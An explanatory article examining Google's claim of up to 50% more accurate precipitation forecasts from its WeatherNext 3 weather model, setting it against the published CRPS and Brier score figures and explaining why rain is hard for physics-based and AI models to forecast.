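# Precipitation forecast accuracy gains reported for Google's WeatherNext 3

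## What Google reported about rain forecasts in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Google DeepMind and Google Research released WeatherNext 3, an AI model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. In the announcement, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), Google promised "up to 50% more accurate precipitation forecasts" to anyone planning a day or more ahead. This was the announcement's only figure on rain for ordinary users. Google expected the largest gains in parts of the world where forecasts had been less dependable. Precipitation includes snow and hail, but most of it is rain.

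The 50% figure appears near the end of the post, in a list of products. Google did not say there how it measured accuracy, which forecast it used for comparison, or which rainfall measurements it used. The company also published two sets of more specific figures, one earlier in the same post and one in its developer documentation. These differ from the 50% figure and from each other, and comparing them requires a few terms from weather forecasting.

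### Grids, lead times, ensembles and baselines

A global weather model divides the Earth's surface into a grid and predicts one value per cell for each quantity, such as temperature or hourly rainfall. The grid spacing limits the detail. On a 25 km grid, a single rainfall value can cover a whole city, even when a shower soaks one side and misses the other.

For most of the history of computer forecasting, global forecasts came from numerical weather prediction (NWP). A supercomputer starts from the present state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid, one short time step after another. Nobody can measure the present state everywhere, so forecasting centres estimate it by combining a wide range of observations with an NWP model. They call the resulting gridded estimate an analysis. A reanalysis is a set of analyses for past decades, all made with one fixed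 system. AI models learn from years of analyses how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving the equations. Most of them also start their forecasts from an analysis.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the release, reports that the newest available global analysis is 6 to 12 hours old. Weather centres make an analysis only every six hours, include observations from up to three hours after its nominal time, and need about three more hours to produce and publish it.

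This delay affects how to read a lead time, which is how far ahead a forecast looks. Rasp and colleagues mostly count lead time from the forecast's nominal start, and they assume that a WeatherNext 3 forecast reaches users seven hours after that. Someone who checks the weather at 4 p.m. therefore gets, at best, a forecast with a nominal start of 9 a.m. Rain at 4 p.m. the next day is 24 hours ahead for that person but 31 hours ahead by the paper's usual count. A forecast with a six-hour lead time would reach users an hour after the time it predicts.

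Small errors in the starting state grow as a forecast runs on, so forecasters produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period whose differences show the uncertainty. If 16 of 64 members predict more than 1 mm of rain in a grid cell, the forecast probability of more than 1 mm there is 25%. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs ENS, the long-standing standard among physics-based ensembles.

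The forecast with which testers compare a new one is the baseline. They score both forecasts for the same times and places with some measure of error, and then calculate:

reduction = 1 − (error of the new forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

If the baseline's average error were 0.40 mm and the new model's were 0.20 mm, the reduction would be 50%. Against a better baseline, with an error of 0.25 mm, the same forecasts would reduce the error by only 20%.

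### The model and the products that use it

WeatherNext 3 predicts rain in hourly steps on a grid of about 10 km. Its predecessor, described in Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025), used six-hour steps and a 25 km grid. Google calls the new model "roughly five times sharper", which fits temperature and humidity, predicted at 5 km, but the rain grid is only two and a half times finer in each direction. A new run starts every hour, because the model takes in fresh images from geostationary satellites alongside ECMWF's analysis. The ensemble has 64 members. According to Google's model overview for developers, only the four main runs of the day extend to 15 days, and the other 20 stop at 48 hours. Google Search, the Gemini app and Google Maps began using the forecasts on the day of the announcement, and researchers and companies can get the data through Google's cloud services. The data include three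 hourly rain predictions, each modelled on a different rainfall record. Google did not specify in its announcement which of the three appears in Search or Maps, and a test result for one does not necessarily hold for another.

### Three versions of the gain

Google also reported improvements in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which forecasters use to measure the error of a probability forecast for an amount. Lower scores are better. At early lead times, the score improved by up to 60% against IMERG, 30% against MRMS and 10% against rain gauges.

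IMERG and MRMS, the records that "against" refers to, are estimates of the rain that actually fell, not competing forecasts. IMERG is NASA's global estimate, drawn mainly from satellites, and MRMS is a similar estimate for the United States, drawn mainly from ground radar. The 60% means that WeatherNext 3's error, measured against IMERG, was up to 60% smaller than another forecast's. Google's post called the other forecasts only "baselines", but Rasp and colleagues, who reported the same three percentages, named them as WeatherNext 2 and ENS. Google's own team ran these tests on forecasts for the whole of 2024, using a version of the model whose training data ended in 2023. The paper's text gives a single maximum for each record and doesn't separate the two baselines.

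The third version of the claim is in the developer documentation. On the research and benchmarks page, Google reported a reduction of up to 50% in both CRPS and the Brier score compared with "numerical weather prediction baselines", using IMERG as the reference record. The Brier score is the mean squared error of a forecast probability for a yes-or-no event, such as more than 1 mm of rain in six hours. The model overview repeats the claim in nearly the same words, and neither page gives a lead time for it.

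| Where it appears | Size of the gain | Score | Reference record | Baseline | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, announcement, list of products | up to 50% | none named | none named | none named | a day or more |
| Google, announcement, section on precipitation; Rasp and colleagues | up to 60%, 30% and 10% | CRPS | IMERG, MRMS and rain gauges, in that order | WeatherNext 2 and ENS, named only in the paper | early |
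| Google, developer documentation | up to 50% | Brier score and CRPS | IMERG | NWP | none named |

The developer version is the closest documented match to the public sentence. Both give the gain as "up to 50%", but there are stronger reasons to connect them. The published CRPS gains reach 50% only on IMERG, with maximums of 30% on MRMS and 10% at rain gauges. Identifying which regions of the world improve most also requires global data, which IMERG provides. MRMS covers only the contiguous United States, and rain gauges are scarce across much of the globe. The lead times are at least compatible too. If 60% is the peak at early lead times, a somewhat lower peak from one day onwards would not be surprising.

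Still, the match is an inference. Google did not connect the two figures in the announcement or the developer documentation, and the main text of the paper contains no 50% figure for rain. The match is weakest on the baseline. The developer figure is a comparison with physics-based forecasts, but Google introduced the 50% sentence by writing that "the update dramatically improves longer term forecasts", which most people would take as a comparison with what Search or Maps showed before the update. Google may have calculated the consumer figure separately, from tests it has not published.

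If the inference is right, "50% more accurate" is a loose way of saying that an error score fell by half. It cannot mean that the share of correct forecasts rose by half, because a rain-or-no-rain forecast that is already right 80% of the time cannot improve that much. If accuracy is defined as the inverse of error, halving the error doubles the accuracy, which is a gain of 100%. A halved score also does not imply that the model missed half as many storms, because CRPS and the Brier score also reward better probabilities on days without storms.

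Elsewhere, Google sometimes gave no percentage for rain. Google DeepMind's product page for *WeatherNext 3* refers only in general terms to "significantly more accurate forecasts". The abstract on DeepMind's publication page for *WeatherNext 3* claims "significantly improved skill" in precipitation over earlier global models, both AI-based and physics-based, but also gives no number.

### How the press carried the number

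Most outlets reported the consumer figure. Gizmodo and Android Authority kept both the "up to" and the restriction to a day or more ahead. The headline of 9to5Google's *Google's WeatherNext 3 AI model in Search, Gemini* gave "50% more accurate precipitation forecasts" without either qualification, but the article quoted Google's full sentence and the CRPS figures. The summary line of Engadget's report, Campbell's *Google's new AI weather model uses live satellite data for higher-resolution forecasts* (2026), gave no number and described the model as "supposed to be much better at predicting precipitation".

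The Ukrainian technology site gagadget gave a larger figure. The summary line of Кратюк's article *Прогнози погоди стануть точнішими* ("Weather forecasts will become more accurate") put the increase in the accuracy of rain and snow forecasts at 60% and attributed it to NASA data. This matches Google's best CRPS result on IMERG, but the summary omits the "up to" and the fact that the result was for early lead times. A reader who saw only this summary would mistake Google's largest published gain for the general one.

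Gear Live (2026) presented the CRPS percentages and the 50% together and pointed out that the team that built the model had also measured them. Google's announcement also cited live tests by an outside evaluator, Brightband, which tracks weather models in operation, to support its claim that WeatherNext 3 is the most accurate global model overall. Google did not cite Brightband for any of the rain percentages.

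Google did not name the regions where it expects rain forecasts to improve most. Its post mentioned Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific in a passage about the 5 km grid and training on weather stations, which apply to temperature and humidity. Gizmodo listed those regions directly after the 50% figure, making them seem to be the places where rain forecasts improve most. They may be, but Google's passage doesn't establish that.

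### What the 50% figure leaves open

How much a forecast improves depends on the score used, since CRPS measures accuracy across all amounts of rain, while the Brier score measures it at one threshold at a time. A model can get much better at telling dry hours from drizzle but improve much less at telling heavy rain from moderate rain.

The reference record probably matters more, since Google reports that the same model gains up to 60% on one record and up to 10% on another. Part of that difference may come from the tests, because Rasp and colleagues scored six-hour totals on IMERG and MRMS but 24-hour totals at the gauges. Part may come from the training, because the model learned to predict IMERG directly. Gauges most directly measure the rain that reaches the ground at one spot, which is what matters to a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

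The meaning of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Halving the error of ENS would be a notable result in meteorology, but users could not infer from it how much their own app had improved unless the app had previously shown ENS forecasts. Lead time matters too, because "a day or more" covers everything from tomorrow to the end of a 15-day forecast, and a gain at one end of that range may not hold at the other.

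The 50% figure is a maximum, so it could come from a single favourable combination of lead time, threshold or region, and the typical gain could be anywhere below it. Google's remark about less reliable regions implies that places that already have good forecasts will see gains of less than 50%. For the contiguous United States, the nearest published indication is the MRMS result of up to 30% at early lead times, which is also a maximum.

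## Why rain has been hard for physics-based and AI weather models

### Clouds smaller than a grid box

Rain forms when moist air rises and cools, its vapour condenses into cloud, and the droplets or ice crystals grow heavy enough to fall. Along a large weather front, the air rises over hundreds of kilometres, and a global model can compute that motion directly from the winds and pressures on its grid. In a summer shower, the rising column may be only about a kilometre across. ECMWF's global model has a grid spacing of about 9 km, so a whole shower can fit inside one grid box, where the model has only one temperature, humidity and wind value for each level of the atmosphere.

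Modellers represent small-scale processes with parameterisations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of those processes from the average conditions in each grid box. For showers, the formula typically checks whether air lifted from near the ground would stay warmer than its surroundings and keep rising. If so, it estimates how much air rises, how much water condenses and how much of that water reaches the ground. Separate formulas handle rain from broad layers of cloud.

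The shower formulas tend to switch on too easily. They release the atmosphere's instability a little at a time, so the model produces too many days of light rain and too few downpours. They also react too fast to the morning sun. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) compares the hour at which summer rain peaks in satellite estimates with the hour in ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, and in a climate model from the US laboratory GFDL. In both, rain peaks too early, especially over land. Modellers have known of this error for decades. It has little effect on daily totals but can ruin an hourly forecast.

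Finer grids help only to a limited extent. Models with a grid spacing of a few kilometres can simulate large storms without a shower formula, but Yuval and colleagues point out that long global runs at that resolution require too much computing and that these models have errors of their own. ECMWF has already halved its spacing from 18 km to 9 km, but *Bridging the scale gap* (Pillosu, Hewson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Hewson in which the change did little to raise the heaviest rainfall totals.

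### What rain gauges show about ECMWF's forecasts

*Precipitation Biases in the ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System*, by Lavers, Harrigan and Prudhomme, measures these errors most directly. It compares a year of forecasts, from June 2019 to June 2020, with daily gauge totals at 5,219 stations. The forecasts came from the control run of ENS, the member that starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere. On the third forecast day, the predicted rain for the year averaged 969.4 mm per station, 8.6% more than the 892.5 mm the gauges recorded.

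Forecasts were too wet or too dry depending on the local climate. In the northern winter half-year, they were 0.31 mm a day too high for the driest tenth of stations and 1.13 mm a day too low for the wettest tenth. This pattern barely changed between the first forecast day and the fifth. Errors caused by a slightly wrong starting state should grow with time, so the steady bias suggests that it comes from how the model produces rain.

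Some of the mismatch, though, comes from comparing the average over a grid box with readings at single points. If 10 mm of rain falls on one fifth of a box and the rest stays dry, the correct value for the box is 2 mm. Four out of five gauges in the box would record nothing and the fifth would record 10 mm, so a perfect forecast for the box would show too much rain at most gauges and far too little at the rest. Pillosu and colleagues describe a comparison of short-range ECMWF forecasts with gauges in which only about 15% of the readings counted as correctly represented. The mismatch is small when strong winds carry widespread rain across an area, and much larger when showers form in light winds.

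Averaging rain over a grid box doesn't change the total, so surpluses and shortfalls should roughly cancel across thousands of gauges. An 8.6% surplus therefore needs another explanation. Lavers and colleagues suspected the siting of the stations. The model's terrain at the matching grid points averaged 439.5 m above sea level, compared with 375.7 m for the stations, and higher ground usually gets more rain. Wind also blows drops past the gauges, which makes the measured totals too low. These effects make it hard to say how much of the global surplus is a true model bias.

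The evidence of model error is stronger in Southeast Asia. Forecasts for 122 stations there totalled 1,815.1 mm over the year, 31.0% more than the 1,385.4 mm measured by the gauges. For one 24-hour period in late June 2019, the model forecast more than 150 mm in places where the gauges recorded very little. Lavers and colleagues traced this to the mei-yu front, the long rain belt that lies across the region in early summer. The model had forecast the front's development incorrectly, with far too much water vapour flowing along the coast.

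A rain forecast can fail because the winds and moisture are wrong, which no cloud formula can correct, or because the model converts correct winds and moisture into the wrong rain. AI models made their first large gains in forecasting winds, temperatures and pressures. They depended on their training data for the conversion into rain.

### Rain in the ERA5 training data

Most global AI weather models learned from ERA5, which covers every hour since 1940 on a grid of about 31 km. ECMWF produces it with the version of its model in use in 2016. For upper-air temperature, wind and pressure, ERA5 stays close to reality because the system keeps correcting the model with observations. But a rainfall total builds up over hours, whereas an analysis is a snapshot of the atmosphere at one moment. *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis* (Lavers, Hersbach and colleagues,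 2023) explains that ECMWF therefore runs short forecasts from the analyses and adds up the rain that falls in them. A daily total in the study combines the first 12 hours of two such forecasts.

ERA5 rain therefore comes mostly from the parameterisation formulas, fed with realistic winds and humidity, and hardly at all from measured rain. Pillosu and colleagues write that ERA5 takes in no rainfall observations. Lavers and colleagues, who work at the centre that produces ERA5, write that it uses no gauge data except in combined radar and gauge estimates, which it has used since 2009 for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. The two accounts agree that it uses no rainfall observations elsewhere.

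*An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring* (Lavers, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compared ERA5 rain from 2001 to 2020 with 24-hour totals at 5,637 stations around the world. ERA5 was generally too wet. Its random errors were smallest in winter outside the tropics and largest within the tropics, where they moved north and south with the seasonal rain belt. For the wettest day of each year, ERA5 usually placed the rain in the right area but underestimated the highest totals. Lavers and colleagues recommended using ERA5 mainly to monitor rain outside the tropics. Their 2023 paper reported that, in this evaluation, ERA5 had too much rain on dry days and too little where mountains force air upwards, and that it handled the convection in tropical cyclones poorly.

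An experiment in the same 2023 paper helps show where the errors come from. When ECMWF combines its model with observations, it produces a 12-hour model run fitted to the observations throughout that period. This run also simulates rain, and its winds and humidity should be better than those of an ordinary short forecast. Lavers and colleagues scored its rainfall at the same 5,637 stations. The typical error, measured as root-mean-square error, fell at 87.5% of them, but the average reduction was only 2.6%. The error from simulating light rain on dry days grew at 73.6% of the stations.

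So a closer fit to the observed atmosphere removed only a small part of the error. Much of the rest probably comes from the conversion into rain and from the mismatch between grid boxes and rain gauges. Both problems would remain even if an AI model predicted the winds perfectly but learned rainfall from ERA5. Training on ERA5 rewards a network for predicting drizzle on days when gauges stayed dry, so a network that learns ERA5 better also reproduces this error more closely.

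A test against ERA5 would also hide the problem, since ERA5 would contain the same drizzle as the forecast. *WeatherBench 2*, by Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues at Google with co-authors from ECMWF, presents a public benchmark for global weather models. It scores all models' rain forecasts against ERA5, but describes this as "a placeholder for more accurate precipitation data". Google Research's *FAQ* for the benchmark states that "analysis datasets should not be used to evaluate precipitation forecasting skill". According to the FAQ, high-quality radar measurements cover only a small part of the globe, and rain in an analysis tends towards what the underlying model would produce. The website still shows rain scores, mainly to demonstrate the method.

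Rasp and colleagues changed one of the benchmark's scoring rules because, they said, ERA5 has too many days with light rain. The benchmark's main score for single rain forecasts sorts each day into dry, light or heavy, and excludes places where dry days are very rare or very common. The score's inventors suggested excluding places with fewer than 10% dry days. In ERA5 this would have removed a large number of grid points, so Rasp and colleagues lowered the limit to 1%.

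A developer who replaces ERA5 with a satellite record takes on the satellite record's own errors. Yuval and colleagues reviewed the comparisons and found that IMERG and a similar global product generally do better than ERA5 on the time of day when rain falls, on extremes and on monthly totals. The evidence is mixed for daily or shorter totals, and ERA5 did better in some regions.

### Why squared error favours blurred rain

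The second problem with the early AI models was the training objective, the number a network learns to minimize. Many of these models used the squared error, which is the difference between forecast and outcome in each grid box, squared and then averaged over all boxes. This works fairly well for temperature, which varies smoothly from box to box. It suits rain less well, because rain is zero in most places most of the time. When rain does fall, the amounts are usually small but occasionally very large, and two neighbouring boxes can have completely different totals.

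In this example, 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring boxes while the other stays dry. The forecaster knows that a storm is coming but can't tell which box it will hit, so each has a 50% chance. The table gives the sum of the squared errors for four possible forecasts.

| Forecast, left and right box | Score if the rain falls on the left | Score if it falls on the right | Average score |
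|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 |
| 0 mm and 10 mm | 100 + 100 = 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 mm and 5 mm | 25 + 25 = 50 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 50 |

The best-scoring forecast is 5 mm in both boxes, which never happens. A sharp forecast in the wrong box scores 200, worse than the 100 for forecasting no rain at all. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the score penalizes the sharp forecast both for the rain it missed and for the rain it wrongly predicted in the neighboring box. Yet that forecast correctly predicted that there would be a storm and how big it would be, and got its location almost right. Most people would find it more useful than a dry forecast.

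More confidence reduces the blur without removing it. If the forecaster is 90% sure of the left box, the best forecast under squared error is 9 mm on the left and 1 mm on the right. Its average score is 18, against 20 for a forecast of 10 mm on the left and none on the right. In general, forecasting the mean of all possible outcomes gives the smallest average squared error. Five days ahead, a storm might pass anywhere within hundreds of kilometres, so the mean is a wide area of light rain. This looks like the drizzle from the parameterisation formulas, although the cause is different.

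A blurred forecast of 5 mm in each box still gives the right total to a reservoir manager whose catchment covers both. But it misleads someone who wants to know whether a street might flood, because neither box appears to be at risk.

Rasp and colleagues measured this blurring in WeatherBench 2, using forecasts for 2020 from models including GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a single future rather than an ensemble. GraphCast's forecasts lost fine detail between six hours and three days ahead, after which the level of detail stayed about constant. Its developers had trained it on forecasts of up to three days, so it had apparently learned the amount of blur that suited that range.

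The ranking for rain then depended on the choice of score. ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, HRES, did best on the score with dry, light and heavy categories. GraphCast and the average of the ENS members, both blurry, did worse. The order reversed on root-mean-square error. The forecasts and the reference record, ERA5, were the same in both cases, so either the physics-based or the AI model could have been called better at rain. GraphCast lost to HRES on the category score even though it was trained on ERA5 rain and scored against ERA5.

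An ensemble can avoid this blurring. In the two-box example, half of the members can put 10 mm on the left and the other half 10 mm on the right. Each member then shows a possible outcome, and together they give a 50% chance of heavy rain in each box. To train a network to do this, developers need an objective that scores the whole set of forecasts against the outcome, rather than one forecast at a time.

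### Rain from Pangu-Weather to WeatherNext 2

The well-known global AI models of 2022 to 2025 solved the blurring problem before the data problem. Huawei's Pangu-Weather avoided both by not predicting rain. At the surface, it predicted only temperature, pressure and the two components of the wind. Users could see where a storm would be but had to get rain forecasts from another source.

GraphCast predicted six-hour rain totals as its fifth surface variable. It was trained on ERA5 with a squared-error objective, so it had both problems. Its developers left rain out of their main comparison with HRES because of the known biases in ERA5 rain, and the model's reputation for beating ECMWF rests on other variables. The WeatherBench 2 result on rain categories shows that success with pressure and wind did not automatically carry over to rain.

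Google DeepMind's next model, GenCast, was a diffusion model that produced an ensemble of forecasts. Like many image generators, it started from random noise and refined it step by step, in this case into a realistic weather map. Different noise leads to a different map, so the forecasts can each be sharp and still place the rain in different locations. GenCast learned 12-hour rain totals from ERA5, but its main results, like GraphCast's, omitted rain.

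WeatherNext 2 reached the same goal by a faster method. Its developers inject random noise into the network itself and train it on CRPS, which rewards an ensemble for covering the outcome without spreading too widely. WeatherNext 2 still relied on the ECMWF system for rain, and according to Rasp and colleagues in the WeatherNext 3 paper, it predicted only rain from analysis data. They name the exclusive use of analysis data as one of the two main shortcomings of current AI weather models, because a forecast inherits any bias in the analysis.

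| Model | Treatment of rain | Form of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | none | single forecast |
| GraphCast | six-hour totals from ERA5, outside the main results | single forecast, blurred |
| GenCast | 12-hour totals from ERA5, outside the main results | ensemble |
| WeatherNext 2 | analysis rain only | ensemble |

Google's figures compare WeatherNext 3 with two baselines, ENS and WeatherNext 2. ENS calculates rain with ECMWF's formulas, and WeatherNext 2 learned to imitate rain of that kind. A new model scored against a satellite record could therefore beat both partly by avoiding ECMWF's biases, even if it predicted storms no better.

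### Models that learned from observed rain

Other AI models had learned from measured rain for years, but they made only short-range forecasts. Google's MetNet-3, from 2023, is the best-known example. It used radar and weather station data for the contiguous United States to forecast rain up to 24 hours ahead at a resolution of about 1 km, and it was more accurate than ENS over that range. MetNet models avoid the blurring problem by predicting a probability for each amount of rain at each place and time, without drawing a map of one possible future. Rasp and colleagues consider this sufficient for the weather at a single location. It is less suitable where the shape and movement of a storm matter, because separate probabilities for neighbouring places do not give the chance that both will be wet at once.

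MetNet-3 needs a dense radar network, which most countries lack. It also covers only one region, and weather crosses a region within a day or two. Rain in Ohio on Friday may depend on air that was over the Pacific on Tuesday, outside the model's input area. In the WeatherNext 3 paper, Rasp and colleagues say this limited spatial context is why such regional models have kept to short-range forecasts, where they have been very successful.

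Google addressed the lack of radar with Global MetNet, a satellite-based global system it described in 2025. Instead of ground radar, the system uses rain estimates from a satellite that carries its own radar, combined with images from geostationary satellites and NWP forecasts. It predicts rain every 15 minutes on a grid of about 5 km, including in parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America where useful short-range forecasts had been scarce. But its forecasts extend only 12 hours, so they don't cover the period "a day or more ahead" to which the 50% figure refers.

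The first strong evidence that training on observed rain also helps at longer range came from NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google Research. Its conventional core solves the equations for large-scale air motion, and a neural network replaces the parameterisation formulas. The original version learned only from ERA5. Yuval and colleagues retrained it using IMERG as the target for rain and ERA5 for temperature, wind and the other atmospheric variables. A small additional network estimates rain from the column of air above each grid point. The model then calculates evaporation from the water budget, so that water is conserved.

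The researchers ran 50-member ensembles from 732 starting times in 2020, a year excluded from the training data, and compared them with ENS on a common grid. NeuralGCM had a lower probability error for rain than ENS on all 15 forecast days when both were scored against IMERG. It also had less bias, more realistic spread between members and better probabilities for unusually wet days. These results held for six-hour and 24-hour totals and over land alone. The advantage in spread fits an earlier finding in WeatherBench 2, where Rasp and colleagues judged ENS well calibrated in general but overconfident about rain.

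NeuralGCM may have outperformed ENS in the 24-hour comparison because it had learned IMERG's peculiarities and ENS had not. To test this, Yuval and colleagues repeated the comparison against a global record they had not used in training, from the Global Precipitation Climatology Project, and NeuralGCM was again more accurate. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since both records merge satellite estimates and adjust them with monthly gauge data, and they may share some errors.

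The grid is a bigger limitation. NeuralGCM ran at 2.8 degrees, which makes a box about 310 km wide at the equator. Over an area of that size the patchiness of rain largely averages out, and the test says little about which town will get wet. Other weaknesses appeared as well:

- NeuralGCM was less accurate than ENS on variables other than rain.
- After the seventh day, its probabilities for very wet days were worse than those from a simple baseline built from past years' weather.
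- Rain over periods shorter than six hours swung up and down unrealistically, probably because the training had used six-hour totals.

The training also exposed a conflict between the two data sources. ERA5's humidity and evaporation are consistent with ERA5's rain, but IMERG often shows a different amount of rain for the same place and time, so a model trained to match both has contradictory targets. The researchers manually reduced the scaling factor for humidity in the training objective 100-fold, which let the model deviate from ERA5's humidity to match IMERG's rain more closely. They called for a single consistent dataset that would make such adjustments unnecessary. WeatherNext 3's developers had no such dataset and instead trained the network to predict ECMWF's rain and two satellite-based estimates as separate quantities.

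## How WeatherNext 3 produces a rain forecast

WeatherNext 3 predicts all three kinds of rain in the same pass through the network as wind, temperature and cloud. Only the last layers, called output heads, are specific to rain, so a rain forecast depends mostly on parts of the model used for every variable.

### Analyses and satellite images

Each forecast starts from two sets of data. ECMWF supplies two analysis frames, six hours apart. Each frame contains temperature, humidity, wind and the height of the pressure surfaces at 13 levels of the atmosphere, on a 25 km grid. It also contains quantities such as sea-level pressure, sea temperature and cloud cover, which the model receives on both the 25 km grid and a 10 km grid.

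Google supplies the other set, which consists of 12 hourly mosaics of images from geostationary satellites. Each satellite stays above a fixed point on the equator, so it always views the same part of the Earth. Google merges images from American, European and Japanese satellites to make each mosaic on a 10 km grid. The mosaics have 11 channels, each covering a narrow band of visible or infrared light.

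The 11 satellite channels carry information about clouds, temperature and water vapour but don't measure rain, so the network learns from past years which patterns go with rain. ECMWF's analysis uses some of these data only indirectly, which Rasp and colleagues argue loses information. Their tests give this some support, as humidity forecasts for the middle and upper atmosphere improved especially strongly over WeatherNext 2, which had no satellite images as input.

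The images also arrive much sooner than an analysis. Google's mosaic is ready about an hour after the satellites take the images. NOAA's *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery*, a similar hourly product from the US weather agency, has four channels and a delay of two to three hours.

Because of this speed, the newest images are later than the forecast's nominal start. A run that starts at 08 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) uses images up to 13 UTC, so the network already has pictures of the clouds for most of the first six hours it forecasts. Users benefit only indirectly, because those hours have passed by the time the forecast comes out. But a test that counts lead time from the nominal start gives WeatherNext 3 an advantage at the shortest lead times over models that start from an analysis alone.

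### From the grids to a mesh and back

The 10 km grid has about 6.5 million points. Weather at one point depends on weather far away, but letting millions of points exchange information directly would take too much computing, so WeatherNext 3 does most of its computation on a coarser mesh. This mesh has 40,962 points, spread almost evenly over the globe and about 120 km apart. It starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and six rounds of splitting every triangle into four produce the corners that serve as its points.

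An encoder turns the values at each grid point into 1,024 numbers and passes them to nearby mesh points. The 25 km and 10 km grids have separate encoders, and the model adds their results on the mesh. A 32-layer transformer then repeatedly updates each mesh point with information from other points. WeatherNext 2 used 24 layers and 768 numbers per point. Decoders carry the results back to the two grids, where the model combines them with a copy of the fine detail that bypassed the mesh.

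WeatherNext 3 produces its 10 km rain map differently from the way a physics-based model produces a 9 km map. ECMWF's model calculates the movement of air from one 9 km box to the next. WeatherNext 3 calculates how weather systems move and develop on a coarser mesh, with roughly 160 fine grid points for every mesh point, and fills in the local pattern from what it has learned about terrain, coasts and clouds. The mesh sometimes leaves faint hexagonal patterns in the rain maps of individual ensemble members.

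Each pass through the network covers six hours and produces a rain map for each hour. WeatherNext 2 needed a second network to fill in the hours between its six-hourly maps. WeatherNext 3 feeds its output back in to forecast the next six hours, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 passes. Each pass uses the two preceding six-hour windows. The model also predicts future satellite images and feeds them back in, which lets information from the real images influence later steps.

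Because WeatherNext 3 works in six-hour blocks, hourly rain in a single ensemble member sometimes jumps between the end of one block and the start of the next. Rasp and colleagues found these jumps to some degree in the IMERG and PARDIG outputs, but not in the analysis output. The jumps are clearest in station temperatures. Google's developer page *Benefits and limitations* describes them as relatively minor in statistics calculated across the whole ensemble.

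### Sixty-four members from one starting state

ECMWF's ENS varies its forecasts by starting its members from slightly different atmospheric states and by adding random changes to the physics. WeatherNext 3 starts all its members from the same analysis and the same images, so the network itself produces all the differences between them, including those that represent errors in the starting state.

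WeatherNext 3 produces varied forecasts by adding random noise inside its neural network. The network regularly rescales its internal numbers as they pass from layer to layer. A short list of random numbers alters this rescaling, so each list in effect creates a slightly different network. Each member of the ensemble gets a new list at every six-hour step.

The method comes from WeatherNext 2. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes using only 32 numbers to vary an output of 87 million values. The same 32 numbers apply at every point on the globe, so changing them to make the forecast for one town wetter also changes the forecast elsewhere. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a related ECMWF model that instead draws separate random numbers for every point of its internal grid. AIFS ENS, one of the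 baselines for WeatherNext 3, was developed from that work.

Noise represents weather that the inputs do not determine, such as which of several growing clouds will become a storm. The network can also be wrong because it learned from a limited number of years. To represent this, Google trained two networks separately, from different random starting values. Their forecasts tend to differ mainly where the training data are ambiguous. WeatherNext 2 had four such networks, but each WeatherNext 3 network is larger and took almost a week to train.

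With only two networks, the developers needed another source of variety, so they used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal connections. Earlier weather models with dropout had produced ensembles whose members were too alike. *U-Cast* (Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) traced this to training objectives such as squared error, which do not reward differences between members. Its own model, trained on CRPS, produced fairly well-calibrated ensembles from dropout alone. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports that, in another model of this type, dropout mainly changed the forecast in the tropics, and the changes then grew where the large-scale flow was unstable.

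WeatherNext 3 uses dropout, which switches off some of the network's connections. During training, the network makes two forecasts of each case with the same connections off. The two forecasts differ only through the noise, so the noise alone must produce the right amount of spread. In real forecasts, the model switches off a separate selection of connections for each ensemble member at each step, which adds to the spread the network learned to produce.

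Dropout compensates for a bias in training. A network adjusts the spread of its forecasts to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. Without a correction, its forecasts would be too similar to each other, making the ensemble overconfident. Rasp and colleagues report that dropout was important for preserving the spread, given the larger network and fewer separately trained copies.

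### Training on pairs of forecasts

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short general proof that squared error rewards blurring. Suppose the real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a correlation of ρ with it. If the forecast itself varies with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error is:

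σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The expected squared error is smallest when σ, the forecast's variation relative to the real variation, equals ρ, the correlation between the forecast and the real values. At a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation has an expected squared error of 1.00, and one with half the real variation has 0.75. The network smooths fine detail most because it is the hardest part to predict.

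WeatherNext 3 trains on CRPS instead. For each case, the network makes two forecasts with different noise, and training compares both with what happened. At each grid box, the score for the pair is:

score = average error of the two forecasts − half the difference between them

Errors here are differences in millimetres and are not squared. The subtraction improves the pair's score when the two differ. The table applies the score to one grid box with a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain and a 50% chance of staying dry.

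| The two forecasts | Score if 10 mm falls | Score if it stays dry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm and 5 mm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 mm and 10 mm | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 mm and 0 mm | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 mm and 0 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ideally, every pair would have one wet and one dry forecast, but the network cannot guarantee this because it makes each forecast without any information about the other. The best it can do is forecast 10 mm half of the time and 0 mm the other half. Half of its pairs will then have one wet and one dry forecast, and its average score will be 2.5, which is better than the average of 5 for a network that always forecasts 5 mm. Under squared error, the network that always forecasts 5 mm scores better, as in the earlier example with two boxes.

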